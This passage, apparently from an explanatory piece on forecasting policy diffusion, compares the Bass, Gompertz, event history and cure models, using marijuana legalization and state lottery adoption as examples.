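A forecaster should also be careful about using these values to predict how the next policy will spread. Boushey had to leave out many policies because the fitting procedure failed, apparently where long gaps separated the adoptions. The remaining sample is therefore weighted toward policies that spread faster than usual. "Stand your ground" laws, which had a long early gap, are the kind of policy that tends to be left out.

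### Imitation or outside influence in the marijuana data

Early adoptions may not show which kind of influence is at work. For the marijuana series up to July 2018, the Bass model's likelihood is highest when q is zero and p is 0.028. In other words, the best fit has no imitation, and each remaining state has a steady chance of just under 3% a year. The logistic version, with p at zero and q at 0.33, makes the same record about a third as probable. This is only weak evidence against imitation, but the two versions lead to very different forecasts:

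| | Outside influence only | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| 25th state | early 2036 | early 2023 |
| States at the end of 2026 | 18 | 39 |

The actual total in December 2026 was 24. A forecaster who picked the curve that fit the data better would have chosen the slower one and been six states too low instead of 15 too high. But the slower curve missed the rapid spread between 2018 and 2023, which the logistic curve had followed fairly well.

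### The Gompertz curve

Some policies spread quickly among willing states and then take decades to win over the rest. The standard asymmetric S for this pattern is the Gompertz curve, named after a nineteenth-century actuary who studied death rates:

dP/dt = rP·ln(K/P)

Its solution is

P(t) = K·e^(−b·e^(−rt)), with b = ln(K/P0)

On a Gompertz curve, the number of new adopters per existing adopter falls by the same percentage every year, while on a logistic curve it barely falls at first. Gompertz adoption is fastest at 1/e, or about 37%, of the ceiling. With a ceiling of fifty states, that is 18 states, compared with 25 on a logistic curve. If both curves start at one state and reach 25 after 13 years, the logistic curve reaches 45 states in year 20 and the Gompertz curve in year 27.

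The spread of state lotteries fits a Gompertz curve better than a logistic one. The number of states with a lottery rose from one in 1964 to 27 in 1986. With a ceiling of 50 states, a logistic curve through those two points reaches 44 in about 1996, and a Gompertz curve does so in about 2005. The actual total reached 44 in 2013, so even the Gompertz curve rises too fast.

The r in this equation is not comparable with the logistic r, so a forecaster can't use a growth rate estimated for one curve in the other. The Gompertz curve also slows down gradually, so it is no better than the logistic curve for a policy that stops spreading abruptly, as marijuana legalization did in 2023.

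### Repeal

The logistic curve can still fit when repeals are few and steady, but not when many jurisdictions repeal a policy at around the same time, as in the reversals that led Connor and Clauset to drop alcohol prohibition. The simplest remedy is to fit one curve to cumulative adoptions and another to cumulative repeals, then subtract the second from the first.

This works only once there are repeals to fit, and no state has yet repealed its recreational marijuana law. The 24 states with such laws have had them for a combined total of about 174 years. That record is consistent with any repeal rate up to about 1.7% per state per year, or 0.4 repeals a year across the 24 states. With no repeals, the total has stalled only because new states stopped adopting.

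A forecaster might still want to allow for repeals happening around the same time, because one out-of-state group can sponsor similar measures in several states. *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026) reports that an out-of-state political action committee led the campaign for the ban on sales that Massachusetts voters rejected in November 2026, and provided much of its money.

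### Event history analysis

Unlike all the curves so far, event history analysis does not treat states as interchangeable. Berry and Berry (1990) introduced the method to the study of state policy in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They used it to combine two explanations that earlier researchers had tested separately: a state's own circumstances and the influence of its neighbors.

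The data have one row per state per year, starting when the policy is first adopted anywhere. Each row records the state's traits and whether it adopted that year. A state has no rows after the year it adopts, because it is no longer at risk of adopting. Berry and Berry's lottery data had about 900 rows covering the 48 contiguous states from 1964 to 1986, and only 3% of the rows were adoptions.

They used a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of traits into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. The version they used for predictions was

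Chance of adopting = Φ(−4.62 + 0.79·E1 + 0.56·E2 + 0.023·income − 1.82·fiscal health + 0.25·neighbors − 0.035·religion)

E1 is 1 in a year with an election for governor. E2 is 1 in a year that is neither an election year nor the year after one. Fiscal health is the state's budget surplus or deficit as a share of its spending. Neighbors is the number of bordering states that already have a lottery. Religion is the percentage of residents who belong to fundamentalist churches, which tend to oppose gambling.

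Take a state in an election year with two lottery neighbors and average values for everything else, which are 89.5 for income in the study's units, −0.09 for fiscal health and 17.6 for religion. The sum is −1.72, and Φ(−1.72) is 0.042, or a 4.2% chance of adopting that year. Changing only the number of neighbors and the year gives:

| Neighbors with a lottery | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
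| Election year | 1.3% | 4.2% | 11.0% | 23.4% |
| Year after an election | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

In Berry and Berry's model, neighbors have a larger effect in election years because of the shape of the normal curve, which makes every trait matter more when the chance of adoption is already higher. The equation has no term that lets the effect of neighbors depend on elections, so Berry and Berry go too far when they interpret the larger effect as support for a theory that outside examples matter most when politicians already have a motive to act. They also count the effect of fiscal health as confirmed, although it was not statistically significant.

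The model can rank states by their chance of adopting next, which no curve fitted to totals can do. But forecasting several years ahead requires future values of the traits. Election dates are known in advance and religious membership changes slowly, but the forecaster has to predict each state's income and budget. The number of neighbors with a lottery depends on the forecast itself. A forecaster would therefore simulate the first year by drawing at random whether each state adopts, update the neighbor counts, simulate the next year, and so on, then repeat the whole simulation many times.

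Event history analysis also needs more adoptions than an early forecast usually has. With fewer than five years of adoptions, Mallinson and Jansa found perfect separation for some policies, meaning that a trait divided adopters from non-adopters so completely that its estimated weight became infinite.

Up to July 2018, no state had legalized marijuana in an odd-numbered year. A model with a variable for odd years would fit this record better than one without it, and would estimate the chance of legalization in an odd year at exactly zero. Of the 15 states that have legalized since then, eight did so in 2019, 2021 or 2023. Overfitting of this kind becomes less severe with more adoptions, though estimates can still change with the period observed.

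Later versions of event history analysis can follow a state through several stages, such as adopting a law and then repealing it.

### Cure models

Standard event history models assume that every state will adopt eventually if the analyst waits long enough. Cure models drop this assumption. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse. Let π be the probability that a state will never adopt the policy, and let S(t) be the probability that a state which will eventually adopt has not done so by year t. The chance that a state still lacks the law in year t is then

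π + (1 − π)·S(t)

A cure model uses one set of weights on a state's traits to estimate the probability that it will ever adopt the policy, 1 − π, and another set to estimate when it will adopt if it does. If all states are alike, 1 − π is the ceiling K. The model can thus replace a single guess about the ceiling with a separate probability for each state.

Those probabilities change as time passes. Suppose π is 40% and states that will eventually adopt have a 10% chance of doing so each year. After ten years without adopting, the probability that a state will never adopt is

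0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9^10) = 66%

After twenty years it is 85%. It never reaches 100%, because a very slow adopter looks just like a state that will never adopt.

For the same reason, π is hard to estimate from early data. In the example, about 12 of the fifty states adopt within five years. About 12 would also adopt if every state were eventually going to, with a yearly chance of 5.5%, and the two cases would stay within half a state of each other throughout those five years. By year 30, the total would be 29 in the example and 41 in the case where every state eventually adopts.

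Mallinson and Jansa caution that a state classed as a permanent non-adopter may still adopt once its politics change. A cure model fitted to data from the first states to expand Medicaid would probably have given several Republican states a high chance of never expanding it, yet some later did.

### Choosing among the models

The models differ most in how much a forecaster has to know before using them:

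| Model | Data needed | Can it say which state is next? | Inputs to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or Gompertz | Adoption dates and a ceiling | No | None |
| Bass | Adoption dates and a ceiling, with enough early years to separate p from q | No | None if the outside push stays constant |
| Event history | Adoption dates and yearly traits for every state | Yes, by ranking their chances | Changing traits and neighbors' adoptions |
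| Cure | The same, preferably up to a plateau | Yes, and which states may never adopt | Changing traits and neighbors' adoptions |

A logistic forecast doesn't require predictions of income or election results because it assumes that the forces driving adoption will continue to act as they have so far. Event history and cure models can drop that assumption, but they then depend on predictions of each jurisdiction's traits, such as income, and errors in those predictions carry over into the adoption forecast. A model that explains past adoptions better than the logistic curve may therefore be less accurate at predicting how many jurisdictions will adopt the policy.

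None of the studies cited here compares these models' forecasts on the same policies. Connor and Clauset did not compare their logistic forecasts with those of a Bass, event history or cure model. It is therefore unknown whether event history and cure models, with the extra data they require, would predict the total number of adopters better than a curve fitted to the adoption dates alone.
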